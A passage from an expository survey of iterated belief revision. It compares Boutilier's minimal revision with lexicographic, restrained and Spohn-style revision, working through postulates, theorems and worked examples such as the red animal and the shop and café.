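| Start | red bird and bird of another colour (tied); red non-bird and non-bird of another colour (tied) | It is a bird |
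| After "it is red" | red bird; bird of another colour; red non-bird and non-bird of another colour (tied) | It is a red bird |
| After "it is not a bird" | red non-bird and non-bird of another colour (tied); red bird; bird of another colour | It is not a bird |

When she saw the colour, she promoted only the red bird. The two non-birds stayed tied, so after the expert's report she has no opinion about the colour. If she had used conditioning or lexicographic revision, she would still believe that the animal is red.

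Her ordering does keep some record of what she saw, because after the first report she still had the conditional belief that the animal is red if it is a bird. If the expert now admits a mistake and says the animal is a bird after all, the red bird moves to the front, and she again believes the animal is red.

### The reason for protecting conditional beliefs

Boutilier called this rule natural revision in *Sequences of Revisions* (1992). He presented it again in *Revision Sequences and Nested Conditionals* (1993) and renamed it "minimal conditional revision" in *Iterated revision and minimal change of conditional beliefs* (1996). Booth and Meyer point out that the idea is already in Spohn's 1988 work.

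His argument starts from the Ramsey test for conditionals. To decide whether to accept "if A, then B", you add A hypothetically to your beliefs, make whatever changes consistency requires, and see whether you then believe B. On this view, an agent accepts the conditional exactly when she believes B given A, so her plausibility ordering determines which conditionals she accepts.

The AGM theory is based on the ideal that an agent should give up as little information as possible when she revises her beliefs. Boutilier objected that the theory applies this ideal only to plain beliefs and leaves conditional beliefs almost unprotected. If conditional beliefs are also information, the agent should give up as few of them as possible too.

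He also had practical uses in mind. An engineer looking for a fault in a machine gets test results one at a time, and one result may point to one component and the next to another. She cannot simply revise by the conjunction of the two findings, because they conflict. But she should not always discard the earlier one, since it may affect how she ought to interpret the later one.

Boutilier arrived at his rule through a simpler one, which he called paranoid revision. Here the agent's ordering has only two levels, the worlds compatible with her beliefs and all the rest. When surprising evidence A arrives, every A-world is on the second level, so they all move to the front together. She then believes only A and its consequences.

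With three levels she can do better. But after she moves the most plausible A-worlds to the front, some worlds may remain on the level they came from, and if she is allowed only three levels, she must choose another level to merge them with. Learning A gives her no reason to think these worlds more or less plausible than before, relative to the worlds on the other levels. So Boutilier dropped the limit on the number of levels and left the remaining worlds where they were.

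### What survives a revision

Boutilier's main theorem describes the agent's conditional beliefs after she learns A:

- If she now believes that B is false, her beliefs given B are the same as before.
- If she does not now believe that B is false, her beliefs given B are the ones she used to have given "A and B".

If she believes that B is false, min(A) contains no B-worlds, so the B-worlds keep their old order and the most plausible of them are the same as before. If she does not believe that B is false, min(A) contains at least one B-world. The B-worlds in min(A) are now ahead of all other B-worlds, and they are the worlds that were most plausible given "A and B".

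The AGM postulates require this second result. In all other cases the agent keeps her conditional beliefs unchanged, so minimal revision preserves as many of them as the postulates allow.

The theorem supports the rule less strongly than it may seem to, because it counts gaining a conditional belief as a change, just like losing one. Before she saw the colour, the observer had no opinion about what colour the animal was if it was not a bird. If she had then ranked the red non-bird above the other one, she would have gained a conditional belief without losing any. In general, breaking a tie can only shrink the set of most plausible B-worlds, so whatever was true in all of them still is. Restrained revision, which breaks ties in favour of the evidence, therefore keeps every conditional belief that minimal revision keeps. Economy is a reason to prefer minimal revision only if an agent should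 avoid gaining conditional beliefs as well as losing them.

### Reducing many revisions to one

Boutilier also proved that any series of minimal revisions leads to the same beliefs as revising the original ordering once by a conjunction of some of the inputs in the series. The agent can work out which inputs these are as she goes along.

If a new input is compatible with her current beliefs, she adds it to the conjunction. If it contradicts them, she finds the latest earlier input after which her beliefs were compatible with the new one. She restores the conjunction she had at that point, discards the inputs that came after it, and adds the new input. If there is no such point, she uses the new input alone. The method works because worlds where the new input is true keep their relative order as long as she disbelieves it.

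In the animal example, "it is not a bird" contradicts what the observer believed after "it is red". There is no earlier input to go back to, so her beliefs are those she would have had if the expert's report had been the only input. When the expert retracts the report, she can go back to the point just after she saw the colour. The two later inputs cancel out, and she revises her original ordering by "it is red and it is a bird".

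This equivalence covers her beliefs but not her whole ordering. Suppose another observer starts with all four worlds tied, and learns first that the animal is red and then that it is a bird. Her ordering is now red bird, then red non-bird, then the other two tied. If she had instead heard "it is a red bird" in one report, the other three worlds would all be tied behind the red bird. Either way, she believes that the animal is a red bird. But if she then learns that it is not a bird, she still believes that it is red only if she heard two separate reports.

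The reduction gives Boutilier an account of nested conditionals, such as "if A, then, if B, then C". By the Ramsey test, an agent accepts this sentence when she would believe C after revising by A and then by B. If B is compatible with what she believes given A, the sentence reduces to "if A and B, then C". Otherwise it reduces to "if B, then C". The account covers only conditionals nested on the right, because the rule does not define revision by a conditional.

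The result is sometimes odd. At the start of the story, "if the animal is red, then, if it is not a bird, it is red" reduces to "if it is not a bird, it is red", so the observer does not accept it, even though the original sentence sounds trivially true. Boutilier concedes that in ordinary speech the first supposition seems to stay in force while we consider the second, as Levi had suggested. He replies that his conditionals describe successive changes of mind, in which a later supposition can replace an earlier one. They can therefore express "if A, then, if A is false after all, B", where combining the two suppositions would give a contradiction.

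He also showed that minimal revision takes little computation when each level of the ordering can be described by a sentence. The agent stores a list of these sentences, most plausible first. When she learns A, she finds the first sentence compatible with A. She moves the worlds at that level where A is true to the front and leaves the others where they are. Each revision adds at most one sentence to the list. To find out whether she believes B given A, she finds the first sentence compatible with A and checks whether it and A together imply B.

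### Confirmation and forgetting

If the agent already believes A, min(A) is the whole front level, so moving it to the front leaves her ordering unchanged. Conditioning and lexicographic revision can change her ordering even when she already believes the evidence.

Under minimal revision, the observer cannot become more firmly convinced of something she already believes by hearing it confirmed. Suppose she believes at a glance that the animal is a bird, and then a park ranger and a zoologist each examine it and agree. She will give up the belief as readily as if neither had spoken. Booth and Meyer cite Friedman and Halpern's point that information can strengthen a belief the agent already has, and take it as a reason to let such information change the ordering.

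A more serious problem is that she can forget true evidence when she receives more true evidence. Take three worlds, with t most plausible, then s, then u. The proposition p is true in s and u, and q is true in t and u. She observes p and then q.

| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | t; s; u | q is true and p is false |
| After p | s; t; u | p is true and q is false |
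| After q | t; s; u | q is true and p is false |

Suppose that u is the actual world. Both observations are then true, and so consistent with each other, but she is back where she started, believing that p is false. Each time, she found a world that fitted the latest observation and was more plausible than u. Conditioning would have left only u, and lexicographic revision would have ranked u first. If p and q keep arriving in turn, the minimal reviser switches between s and t forever.

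If she had observed q first, it would have changed nothing, and observing p would then have led her to believe p and disbelieve q. Boutilier proved that the agent always ends up believing the later input and disbelieving the earlier one when each, taken alone, would lead her to disbelieve the other. This dependence on order did not trouble him. He loosely compares a sufficiently surprising input to one of Thomas Kuhn's paradigm shifts, after which something the agent accepted earlier is "as vulnerable as any other fact". The comparison is reasonable if the earlier input was a hypothesis that depended on her old view. It is less convincing if she saw that p was true and only her prior, not anything she has seen since, counts against it.

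### The argument from the red animal

Darwiche and Pearl used the strange animal as a counterexample to minimal revision. As Booth and Meyer report the case, the argument has five steps:

1. At the start, the observer believes that the animal is a bird. Given that it is not a bird, she has no opinion about its colour.
2. After seeing that it is red, she still believes that it is a bird.
3. The expert's report contradicts this belief. Under minimal revision, she must therefore end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had received the report without seeing the colour.
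4. So she ends up with no opinion about the colour.
5. But she ought to believe that the animal is red, because learning that it is not a bird gives her no reason to doubt it.

The third step applies the general property that if the agent disbelieves B after learning A, then learning A followed by B leads to the same beliefs as learning B alone. Booth and Meyer note that this property and the standard postulates together characterise minimal revision. A defender of the rule therefore has to dispute either the description of the case or the final judgement about it.

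Changing the description does not help much. If the observer's prior already made the red non-bird more plausible than the other non-bird, she would get the right answer, but only because she expected any non-bird to be red. What she saw would make no difference. With the opposite prior, she would come to believe that the animal is not red, despite having seen that it is.

The final judgement depends on colour and kind being unrelated. If birds were the only red animals in the area, the expert's report would be a good reason to doubt the colour. Booth and Meyer allow for this in the postulate they draw from the example: if A is compatible with what the agent would believe after learning B alone, she should believe A after learning A and then B. Minimal revision violates this postulate, though it satisfies the four that Darwiche and Pearl proposed. The example with t, s and u does not violate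 the postulate, because on learning q alone the agent would believe p is false.

A review of *Iterated revision and minimal change of conditional beliefs* gives an example in which the judgement is even harder to dispute. An agent believes only that Bob is not a Scotsman and what follows from this. She learns that there is life on Mars, and then that Bob is a Scotsman. If she revises minimally and her prior does not connect the two subjects, she loses her belief about Mars when she learns about Bob.

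The reviewer also derived a worse result, that any surprising input would wipe out all the agent's other beliefs. Veronica Becher pointed out to the reviewer that this does not follow. The derivation assumes that a set of beliefs determines how the agent revises it, whereas Boutilier's rule uses the whole ordering. The Mars example does not need that assumption.

The order of the observations also matters in a way that is difficult to justify. Suppose again that all four worlds start out tied. If the observer learns first that the animal is a bird and then that it is red, she has the same ordering as in the original story, and the expert's report makes her lose her opinion about the colour. If she learns first that it is red, she keeps her opinion, as we saw above. In both cases she made the same two observations and believed, before the report, that the animal was a red bird.

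### Evidence that depends on current beliefs

Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, agrees that minimal revision goes wrong in cases like these, but argues that it is right for a different kind of evidence. In his example, Bruno's cat escapes from its cage in a railway station. Bruno believes it has left the station, so he goes outside to look for it and hears meowing from under a truck. Then a station employee phones to say that the cat is in one of the station's rooms. Bruno should now believe that his cat is not outside, but he should still believe that he heard meowing.

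In the other version of the story, Bruno hears nothing, but he sees something under the truck that moves like a cat. He takes it for a cat because he thinks his own cat is out there. After the phone call he no longer has that reason, so he should have no firm opinion about what he saw.

Both versions have the form "x", then "y", then "not x", where x is "the cat is outside". A policy that takes only these propositions as input treats both versions alike, so it cannot be right about both. The results below assume that Bruno starts with all worlds tied.

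| What y stands for | What Bruno should believe about y at the end | Minimal revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There was meowing" | It is true | No opinion (wrong) | It is true (right) |
| "There is a cat under the truck" | No opinion | No opinion (right) | It is true (wrong) |

Liberatore explains the difference by showing that minimal revision treats every input as if it came with a condition. Bruno accepts "there was meowing" only in the form "if my cat is outside, there was meowing", which no longer applies once he learns that the cat is inside.

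To make this exact, Liberatore defines a second operation, uncontingent revision, which takes a conditional "if P, then A" as input. It puts all the P-worlds where A is true ahead of all the P-worlds where A is false, and leaves the worlds where P is false where they are. Without a condition, this is lexicographic revision. He proves that minimal revision by A is the same as uncontingent revision by "if Q, then A", where Q contains every world at least as plausible as the most plausible A-worlds. If A is compatible with the agent's beliefs, Q contains only her most plausible worlds. If A is incompatible with them, Q extends down the ordering to the first level that contains an A-world, because otherwise the condition would rule out A.

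On this analysis, the rule does not suit the kind of evidence in Darwiche and Pearl's example. The observer could see that the animal was red whether or not it was a bird. Suppose instead that a companion also took the animal for a bird, inferred that it could fly, and told her so. After the expert's report, she should have no opinion about whether it can fly, and minimal revision gives this result.

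Liberatore also identifies a principle behind the rule that he calls naivety, under which a world stays as plausible as it was until some evidence counts against it. He does not recommend it for every purpose. In one of his examples, a man hears that he will go bankrupt unless he finds the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow, then that he also needs the Holy Grail, and finally that he also needs a gift from Santa Claus. The world in which all three exist and he stays solvent remains among the most plausible, because none of these reports contradicts it.

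The defence works for a narrower range of evidence than the story suggests, because Q reflects all of Bruno's current beliefs, not only those that bear on the input. Suppose he learns that his cat is outside, then that his train is late, and then he sees the shape under the truck and takes it for a cat. If he has revised minimally each time and now finds out that the train is on time, he still believes that his cat is outside, but he no longer has an opinion about whether the shape is a cat. When he saw the shape, he promoted only worlds where the train was late, so he loses his belief about the shape along with the unrelated one about the train.

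He can avoid this by using uncontingent revision with the relevant condition written out, as in "if my cat is outside, that is a cat". He then keeps his belief about the shape if the train turns out to be on time, and gives it up if his cat turns out to be inside. But when he sees the shape, he has to know which of his beliefs led him to take it for a cat.

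## What each policy does with surprising evidence

Conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision can produce different results after only three reports. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a shop and a café are open. There are four worlds: both are open, only the shop is, only the café is, or neither is. She starts with all four equally plausible. She is told that the shop is open, then that the café is open, and finally that they are not both open.

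| Stage | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all four tied | all four tied | all four tied |
| After "the shop is open" | both and shop only (tied) | both and shop only (tied); café only and neither (tied) | both and shop only (tied); café only and neither (tied) |
| After "the café is open" | both | both; café only; shop only; neither | both; shop only; café only and neither (tied) |
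| After "they are not both open" | no worlds left | café only; shop only; neither; both | shop only; both; café only and neither (tied) |

Any two of these reports are consistent, but all three together are not, so she has to give something up. Conditioning doesn't let her do this, so it leaves her with no worlds. If she revises lexicographically, she keeps the report about the café and drops the one about the shop. If she revises minimally, she does the opposite.

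After the second report, she believes that the shop and the café are both open under either policy, but the two orderings already differ. Lexicographic revision has moved the café-only world ahead of the shop-only world, because the report about the café is true in it. Minimal revision has promoted only the world where both are open, so the shop-only world keeps the lead it gained from the first report. If the first two reports had come in the opposite order, the lexicographic reviser would have ended up believing that only the shop is open, and the minimal reviser that only the café is.

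Nothing in the story makes one report more trustworthy than another. If the agent accepts the last report, the cautious conclusion is that exactly one of the two is open and that she does not know which. Neither policy allows this, because each has already ranked one of the two worlds as more plausible than the other by the time the last report arrives.

### Three equations

Let Bel(A) stand for what the agent would believe if she learned A, starting from her present ordering, and Bel(A, B) for what she would believe if she learned A and then B. Each policy has its own equation:

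- Conditioning: Bel(A, B) = Bel(A and B).
- Lexicographic revision: Bel(A, B) = Bel(A and B) if A and B are consistent, and Bel(B) otherwise.
- Minimal revision: Bel(A, B) = Bel(A and B) if B is compatible with Bel(A), and Bel(B) otherwise.

An agent learns A and then B. If B is compatible with what she believes after learning A, all three policies give the same result, as the AGM postulates require. They differ when B is surprising, that is, when it contradicts those beliefs. Minimal revision then gives her the beliefs she would have if she had learned only B. Lexicographic revision uses both A and B if they are consistent, and only B if they are not. Conditioning also uses both, but if no remaining world satisfies them, it leaves her no worlds on which to base her beliefs.

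The equations follow from what each policy does to the B-worlds. Conditioning on A keeps only the B-worlds where A is also true, in their old order. Lexicographic revision puts those worlds ahead of all other B-worlds. If A is false in every B-world, the B-worlds keep their old order. Minimal revision promotes some B-worlds if B is compatible with Bel(A), and otherwise leaves them all in their old order.

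We can apply the equations to the ordering that results from learning "the shop is open", with A as "the café is open" and B as "they are not both open". Learning A would make the agent believe that both are open, so B would then be surprising. The minimal reviser ignores the report about the café and revises by B alone, so she believes that only the shop is open. The lexicographic reviser can accept both A and B, since both are true if only the café is open. An agent who conditions already deleted the café-only world when she learned that the shop was open.

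Rott (2007), in *Bounded Revision*, points out that such equations determine the agent's plausibility ordering as well as her beliefs. Her whole ordering after A can be reconstructed from what she would believe after A followed by each possible B. Each equation, together with the AGM postulates, is therefore a complete description of a policy.

### The charge of temporal incoherence

In the test, the lexicographic reviser ranks the third report above the second and the second above the first. The minimal reviser also ranks the third report highest, but puts the first above the second. Rott (2003), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief. Part II*, concludes that minimal revision treats the recency of information incoherently, a problem he calls "temporal incoherence", and that lexicographic revision does better in this respect. As Booth and Meyer quote him, the minimal reviser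 accepts the latest input without reservation but treats the one before it "with utter disrespect".

The objection is that she gives each report the highest priority when it arrives and the lowest as soon as the next surprise comes, although she has learned nothing about its source in between. She could avoid this objection even by consistently preferring older reports.

A defender could reply that the latest input takes priority because the model describes what happens once the agent has decided to accept it, not because it is recent, and that the order of earlier inputs need not matter in the same way. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but she still needs a reason for preferring the shop to the café. The first report favoured the shop-only world over the café-only world, and the second did the opposite. Under minimal revision, only the first of these preferences has an effect, because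 when the second report arrived, it was already true in a more plausible world.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision, which relate the result of learning A and then B to the result of learning B alone. They proved that, given the AGM postulates, each of the four is equivalent to a condition on how the ordering changes when the agent learns A.

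| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If B implies A, learning A and then B leads to the same beliefs as learning B alone. | Any two A-worlds keep their order. |
| DP2 | If B contradicts A, learning A and then B leads to the same beliefs as learning B alone. | Any two worlds where A is false keep their order. |
| DP3 | If she would believe A after learning B alone, she believes A after learning A and then B. | If an A-world came before a world where A is false, it still does. |
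| DP4 | If she would not disbelieve A after learning B alone, she does not disbelieve A after learning A and then B. | If an A-world was at least as plausible as a world where A is false, it still is. |

DP1 makes an earlier report redundant when a more specific one follows. DP2 lets the later of two contradictory reports prevail. DP3 and DP4 prevent learning A from making A harder to believe.

Lexicographic revision satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, since it puts every A-world ahead of every world where A is false and keeps the old order within each group. Minimal revision also satisfies them. It promotes only the most plausible A-worlds, so the order among A-worlds stays the same. The order among worlds where A is false also stays the same, and no A-world becomes less plausible relative to any of them.

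Conditioning satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4 but violates DP2, because two contradictory reports leave the agent with no worlds. DP3 and DP4 hold because they apply only when some A-world fits B, and conditioning on A keeps that world.

DP2 is also the most disputed of the four. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann first pointed out that it conflicts with the original AGM framework if a revision may depend only on the agent's current beliefs. Suppose one agent believes that the café is open and the shop is shut, and another believes that both are shut. Both agents learn that both businesses are open, so they now have the same beliefs. Then they learn that the shop is shut. According to DP2, each should believe what she would have believed after the last report alone, so the first should believe that the café is open and the second that the café is shut. A rule that depends only on current beliefs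 would have to give both agents the same result. This is one reason to define revision on orderings instead of sets of beliefs.

Jin and Thielscher show that without DP2, the other postulates would allow an agent to discard every belief except a surprising report and its consequences. Boutilier's paranoid revision, which Rott calls amnesic, does this and still satisfies the AGM postulates, DP1, DP3 and DP4. Suppose an agent believes that at least one of the shop and the café is open, hears that the shop is open, and then hears that it is shut after all. DP2 requires her to conclude that the café is open, but an amnesic agent has no opinion about it.

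Jin and Thielscher also defend DP2 against the complaint about compound reports discussed in the red bird example. They reply that the model treats each input as a single piece of information, and that if the agent had learned the two facts separately, a good policy would let her keep the one that the later report does not contradict. This describes the model fairly, but someone still has to decide whether a report contains one piece of information or two.

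### Independence and recalcitrance

Minimal revision satisfies all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates but violates the one that Booth and Meyer drew from the strange animal example. Jin and Thielscher separately proposed the same postulate and call it Independence. Under Independence, if the agent would not disbelieve A after learning B alone, she should believe A after learning A and then B. This means that if an A-world was at least as plausible as a world where A is false, it must be strictly more plausible than that world once she has learned A. Independence implies DP3 and DP4.

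If the third report in the test is instead that the shop is shut after all, the minimal reviser fails in the same way. It stops believing that the café is open, just as the observer lost her opinion about the animal's colour.

Jin and Thielscher explain this in terms of dependence. A belief depends on another if the agent would give it up on learning that the other was false. When a minimal reviser learns that the café is open, she does not acquire the conditional belief that it is open even if the shop is shut, so her new belief depends on her old belief that the shop is open. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates cannot prevent this because they only require her to keep conditional beliefs she already has or to avoid gaining unsuitable ones, not to acquire new ones.

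Booth and Meyer call a policy admissible if it satisfies the AGM postulates, DP1, DP2, Independence and a stricter version of Extensionality. Darwiche and Pearl's version requires only that logically equivalent inputs lead to the same beliefs, so "the shop is open" and "it is not the case that the shop is not open" could still produce different orderings. Booth and Meyer require the whole ordering to be the same. Of the three policies, only lexicographic revision is admissible.

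Recalcitrance requires that an earlier input still be believed after revision by any later input consistent with it. This is stronger than Independence, and it means that after revision by A, every A-world must come before every world where A is false. DP1 and DP2 fix the order within each of these two groups, so the whole ordering is determined. Lexicographic revision is therefore the only policy that satisfies the AGM postulates, DP1, DP2 and recalcitrance.

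Nayak and his co-authors support recalcitrance with an example. An agent believes that Tweety is a singing bird. If she learned that Tweety was not a bird, she would still believe it sang, and if she learned that it did not sing, she would still believe it was a bird. She now learns that Tweety is not a bird, and then that it does not sing. They claim the only reasonable conclusion is that Tweety is neither a bird nor a singer. Independence does not require this conclusion, because the second report alone would have left her believing that Tweety was a bird.

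Jin and Thielscher answer that it depends on what she believed before. If she was firmly convinced that Tweety was a bird if it did not sing, she may reasonably return to the view that it is a bird. In their own example, Alice's parents taught her that nobody who has told a lie is a good person. After a first date with Bob, she believes he is a good person, but a reliable friend then tells her he is a liar. Recalcitrance requires Alice to go on believing that Bob is good and reject what her parents taught her, simply because a good liar is logically possible. Jin and Thielscher think it at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob. The two examples have the same structure, but people judge them differently depending on how firmly they imagine the original belief was held, which a policy that obeys recalcitrance cannot take into account.

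### Restrained revision as a middle course

Restrained revision makes the fewest changes that admissibility allows. When the agent learns A, the most plausible A-worlds go to the front. For any other two worlds x and y, x ≤′ y holds in the new ordering in two cases:

1. x came strictly before y in the old ordering.
2. x and y were tied, and either A is true in x or A is false in y.

She can do this in two steps. First she breaks every tie between A-worlds and non-A-worlds in favour of the A-worlds. Then she applies minimal revision. Odile Papini had already studied the first step, which in effect revises the new input by the old ordering.

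In the test, restrained revision gives the following orderings:

| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| After "the shop is open" | both and shop only (tied); café only and neither (tied) |
| After "the café is open" | both; shop only; café only; neither |
| After "they are not both open" | shop only; both; café only; neither |

The agent ends up with the same beliefs as the minimal reviser, that the shop is open and the café is not. But the café-only world is now more plausible than the world where neither is open, so if she learns that the shop is shut after all, she will believe that the café is open.

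Booth and Meyer, following Nayak and his co-authors, say that A and B counteract if learning either one alone would make the agent disbelieve the other. In the equation for restrained revision, Bel(A, B) = Bel(B) if A and B counteract, and Bel(A, B) = Bel(A and B) otherwise. Under the lexicographic equation, she ignores A only if it is logically inconsistent with B. Under the minimal equation, she ignores A whenever learning it would make her disbelieve B.

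Restrained revision gives Alice the answer Jin and Thielscher find reasonable, and it keeps the observation that the creature in the wildlife park is red. But in the murder case it leads to the conclusion that Mary did it and John did not, which Darwiche and Pearl reject.

Booth and Meyer prove more generally that if each input in a series is, on its own, compatible with the agent's initial beliefs, all of those beliefs survive the series. This is why, in the test, she still believes the shop is open, because neither of the two later reports alone contradicts that belief. The same argument works for minimal revision, because each input then promotes only worlds that were most plausible at the start.

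The result can also count against minimal revision, as in an example that Booth and Meyer credit to an anonymous referee. A teacher believes that one of the boys in her class, rather than one of the girls, won a mathematics competition. She interviews the boys in turn, and each says that either he or one of the girls won. Under minimal revision, she continues to believe that a boy won, because each statement is compatible with her initial belief, and after the last interview she believes that the last boy she spoke to won. But if there are at least two boys and they are all telling the truth, the winner must be a girl. Lexicographic revision and conditioning both give this answer.

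Booth and Meyer say restrained revision shows that temporal incoherence can be dealt with. Under this policy, an input can no longer lose all its influence as soon as a surprising one arrives, unless the two counteract. But another property they prove leads to an odd result. Suppose the agent believes the café is open and has no opinion about the shop, with the two unrelated in her ordering. She learns that the shop is open, then that it is shut, and then that the café is shut.

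| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Start | both and café only (tied); shop only and neither (tied) |
| After "the shop is open" | both; café only; shop only; neither |
| After "the shop is shut" | café only; both; shop only; neither |
| After "the café is shut" | shop only; café only; both; neither |

The restrained reviser ends up believing that the shop is open, although it was last reported shut and the news about the café has no bearing on it. The first report broke the tie between the two worlds where the café is shut, and the second could not reverse their order. The lexicographic reviser would believe that the shop is shut, and the minimal reviser would have no opinion. Restrained revision therefore protects early evidence even when later evidence directly contradicts it.

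In *Bounded Revision*, Rott objects that minimal revision is too conservative and lexicographic revision too radical, and he proposes a different policy between them, bounded revision. Booth and Meyer themselves do not recommend restrained revision for every case, and they think an agent should often change policy from one input to the next.

### What the elementary operators have in common

Lexicographic, restrained and minimal revision recur in surveys of the subject, though many other policies also satisfy the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates. In *Elementary Belief Revision Operators*, Chandler and Booth (2022) distinguish these three from the rest by a principle they adapt from voting theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the new order of two worlds depend only on their old order and on whether the input is true in each. The principle exempts the most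 plausible worlds where the input is true, since the AGM postulates already put those first.

Chandler and Booth prove that the three operators, which they call elementary, are the only ones that satisfy this principle together with the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates. They first show that the principle forces the agent to treat every pair of worlds by the same rule. DP1 and DP2 settle what happens when the input A is true in both worlds or in neither. DP3 settles what happens when an A-world is already ahead of a world where A is false. This leaves two choices:

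| A-world tied with a world where A is false | A-world behind a world where A is false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| stays tied | stays behind | minimal revision |
| moves ahead | stays behind | restrained revision |
| moves ahead | moves ahead | lexicographic revision |
| stays tied | moves ahead | impossible |
| stays tied or moves ahead | becomes tied | impossible |

The last two rows fail because they would not produce an ordering that respects DP1. Suppose A is true in x and z but false in y. For the fourth row, let x and y be tied, with z behind them. x and y stay tied while z moves ahead of y, so z moves ahead of x, but DP1 requires x to stay ahead of z. For the last row, let y come first, then z, then x. Both z and x become tied with y, and so with each other, but DP1 requires z to stay ahead of x.

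Without the exemption for the most plausible A-worlds, only lexicographic revision is left. Chandler and Booth derive this from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for combining several people's rankings of at least three options into one. Arrow proved that any method that respects unanimous preferences, works for every set of rankings and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail. In belief revision, the old ordering and the input take the place of two voters. Success requires the agent to believe the input, so the old ordering cannot be the dictator. If the input is the dictator, every world where it is true comes ahead of every world where it is false, as recalcitrance requires.

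The theorem explains why the three operators form a natural group, but it is a weak argument for using any of them. The independence principle implies that two agents with the same ordering must respond identically to every series of inputs, which Chandler and Booth acknowledge is controversial.

### Can single revisions settle repeated ones?

In *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, Booth and Chandler argue against the view that an agent's dispositions to revise once determine what she should believe after revising twice. In its stronger form, the view is that the result of learning A and then B depends only on how she would respond to A, to B and to logical combinations of the two. The equations for lexicographic, restrained and minimal revision all imply the stronger form.

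In their main counterexample, Sam and Pam have been invited to a party so far out of town that the agent believes neither will go. If she learned that one of them was going, she would still believe that the other was not, and if she learned only that at least one was going, she would not know which. The most plausible world in her ordering is therefore the one where neither goes. The two worlds where exactly one goes are tied for second, and the world where both go is last. She now learns that Pam is going, and then that Sam is going.

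Booth and Chandler describe two versions. In the first, she believes that Sam and Pam have never met, so she should conclude that both are going, because the news about Sam has no bearing on Pam. In the second, she believes that they dislike each other and are unlikely to attend the same party. If she holds this belief firmly enough, she may reasonably conclude that Pam has made other plans. Her ordering of the four worlds is the same in both versions, so each policy gives the same result in both. Lexicographic revision leads her to believe that both are going, which is right only in the first version, while minimal and restrained revision lead her to believe that only Sam is going, which is right only in the second.

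One could reply that the four worlds should also specify whether Sam and Pam dislike each other. The agent would then have a different ordering in each version, so the example would not refute the weaker view that a sufficiently detailed ordering determines how to revise repeatedly. It would still refute all three policies, because their equations involve only the agent's responses to combinations of "Pam is going" and "Sam is going", and these are the same in both versions.

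Booth and Chandler reject the weaker view too. They imagine an agent whose only concepts are the two propositions. She could still take Sam's attendance as a reason to think that Pam was not going, or take it as irrelevant, and they see no ground for calling either attitude irrational. They also find it unattractive to restrict the view to agents with more concepts, because different agents would then need different kinds of model. This part of their argument is less secure, since it is hard to say what, other than another of her beliefs, makes the limited agent treat Sam's attendance as a reason.

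Booth and Chandler describe a second pair of cases, in which she believes that neither Sam nor Pam will go because the party has been cancelled. If she then learned that Pam is going, she would have no opinion about Sam. In one version, she thinks that Sam and Pam avoid each other whenever they are going through a bad patch, but she does not know whether they are going through one now. Booth and Chandler say that if she learns that Pam is going and then that Sam is, she may suspend judgement about Pam. But the news about Sam is compatible with everything she believes at that point, so Vacuity requires her to keep believing that Pam is going. The example is therefore an objection to the AGM postulates, like the case of Verdi, Bizet and Satie. It does not show that someone who accepts the postulates needs more than an ordering.

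Booth and Chandler argue that the problem arises because an ordering does not record whether the agent takes one proposition as evidence against another. In *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* they use a richer model, in which each world has two positions on a common scale. The better position applies when the input is true in that world, and the worse one when it is false. When the agent learns A, she orders the worlds by the positions that apply, then moves the most plausible A-worlds to the front so that she believes A.

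This model can distinguish the first two versions of the party. When the agent learns that Pam is going, the world where both go takes its better position and the world where only Sam goes takes its worse one. She will later conclude that both are going if the both-go world is now ahead, and that only Sam is going if it is behind. Her original ordering can be the same in either case, since it depends only on the better positions. Lexicographic revision is the special case in which every better position is ahead of every worse one. Restrained revision also fits the model, but minimal revision does not, because it violates Independence, which the model guarantees.

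The richer model has the original problem one level up. It determines the agent's new ordering after she learns A, but not the new pairs of positions she will need for the next input. Booth and Meyer had foreseen this difficulty for any attempt to add structure to the ordering. They conjectured that at some level the constraints would leave only one way to revise, but left the question open.

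## Spohn's objections and his degrees of disbelief

In the party example, the agent had reason to respond differently to the same two reports in the two versions of the story, although her plausibility ordering was the same in both. Wolfgang Spohn had already concluded in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) that an ordering is not enough to describe an agent who has to revise repeatedly. He considered two rules for changing an ordering, now called lexicographic and minimal revision, rejected both, and replaced the ordering with numbers.

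### The two rules he rejected

Spohn describes an agent's state by a well-ordered partition, which divides the worlds into non-empty levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, with each world in exactly one level. E₀ contains the worlds she does not disbelieve at all, E₁ those she disbelieves least, and so on. With finitely many worlds, a well-ordered partition is a plausibility ordering written as a list.

Suppose evidence A arrives. One rule is to list all the A-worlds, level by level, and then all the other worlds, level by level, crossing out any level that is left empty. This is lexicographic revision. Spohn objected that an agent who follows it cannot undo a revision, because crossing out the empty levels destroys information. The strange animal shows how. Two observers with different orderings both see that it is red:

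| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | red bird and bird of another colour; red non-bird and non-bird of another colour | red bird; bird of another colour; red non-bird; non-bird of another colour |
| After, with empty levels | red bird; red non-bird; bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour | red bird; (empty); red non-bird; (empty); (empty); bird of another colour; (empty); non-bird of another colour |
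| After, without empty levels | red bird; red non-bird; bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour | red bird; red non-bird; bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour |

If the lists include the empty levels, we can recover each observer's old ordering by cutting their list in half and merging the halves level by level. Without the empty levels, the two lists are identical, so we can't tell which ordering each observer had before.

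Spohn also objected that the order of the evidence matters even when the pieces of evidence are logically independent. We have seen that learning "it is red" and "it is not a bird" in different orders produces different orderings. Learning both in a single report produces a third ordering, with the red non-bird first, the two birds tied behind it, and the other non-bird last. Spohn accepts that order may matter when reports conflict, but thinks information normally just accumulates. The agent's beliefs are the same in all three cases, so the objection concerns only what she would believe if one of the reports turned out to be wrong.

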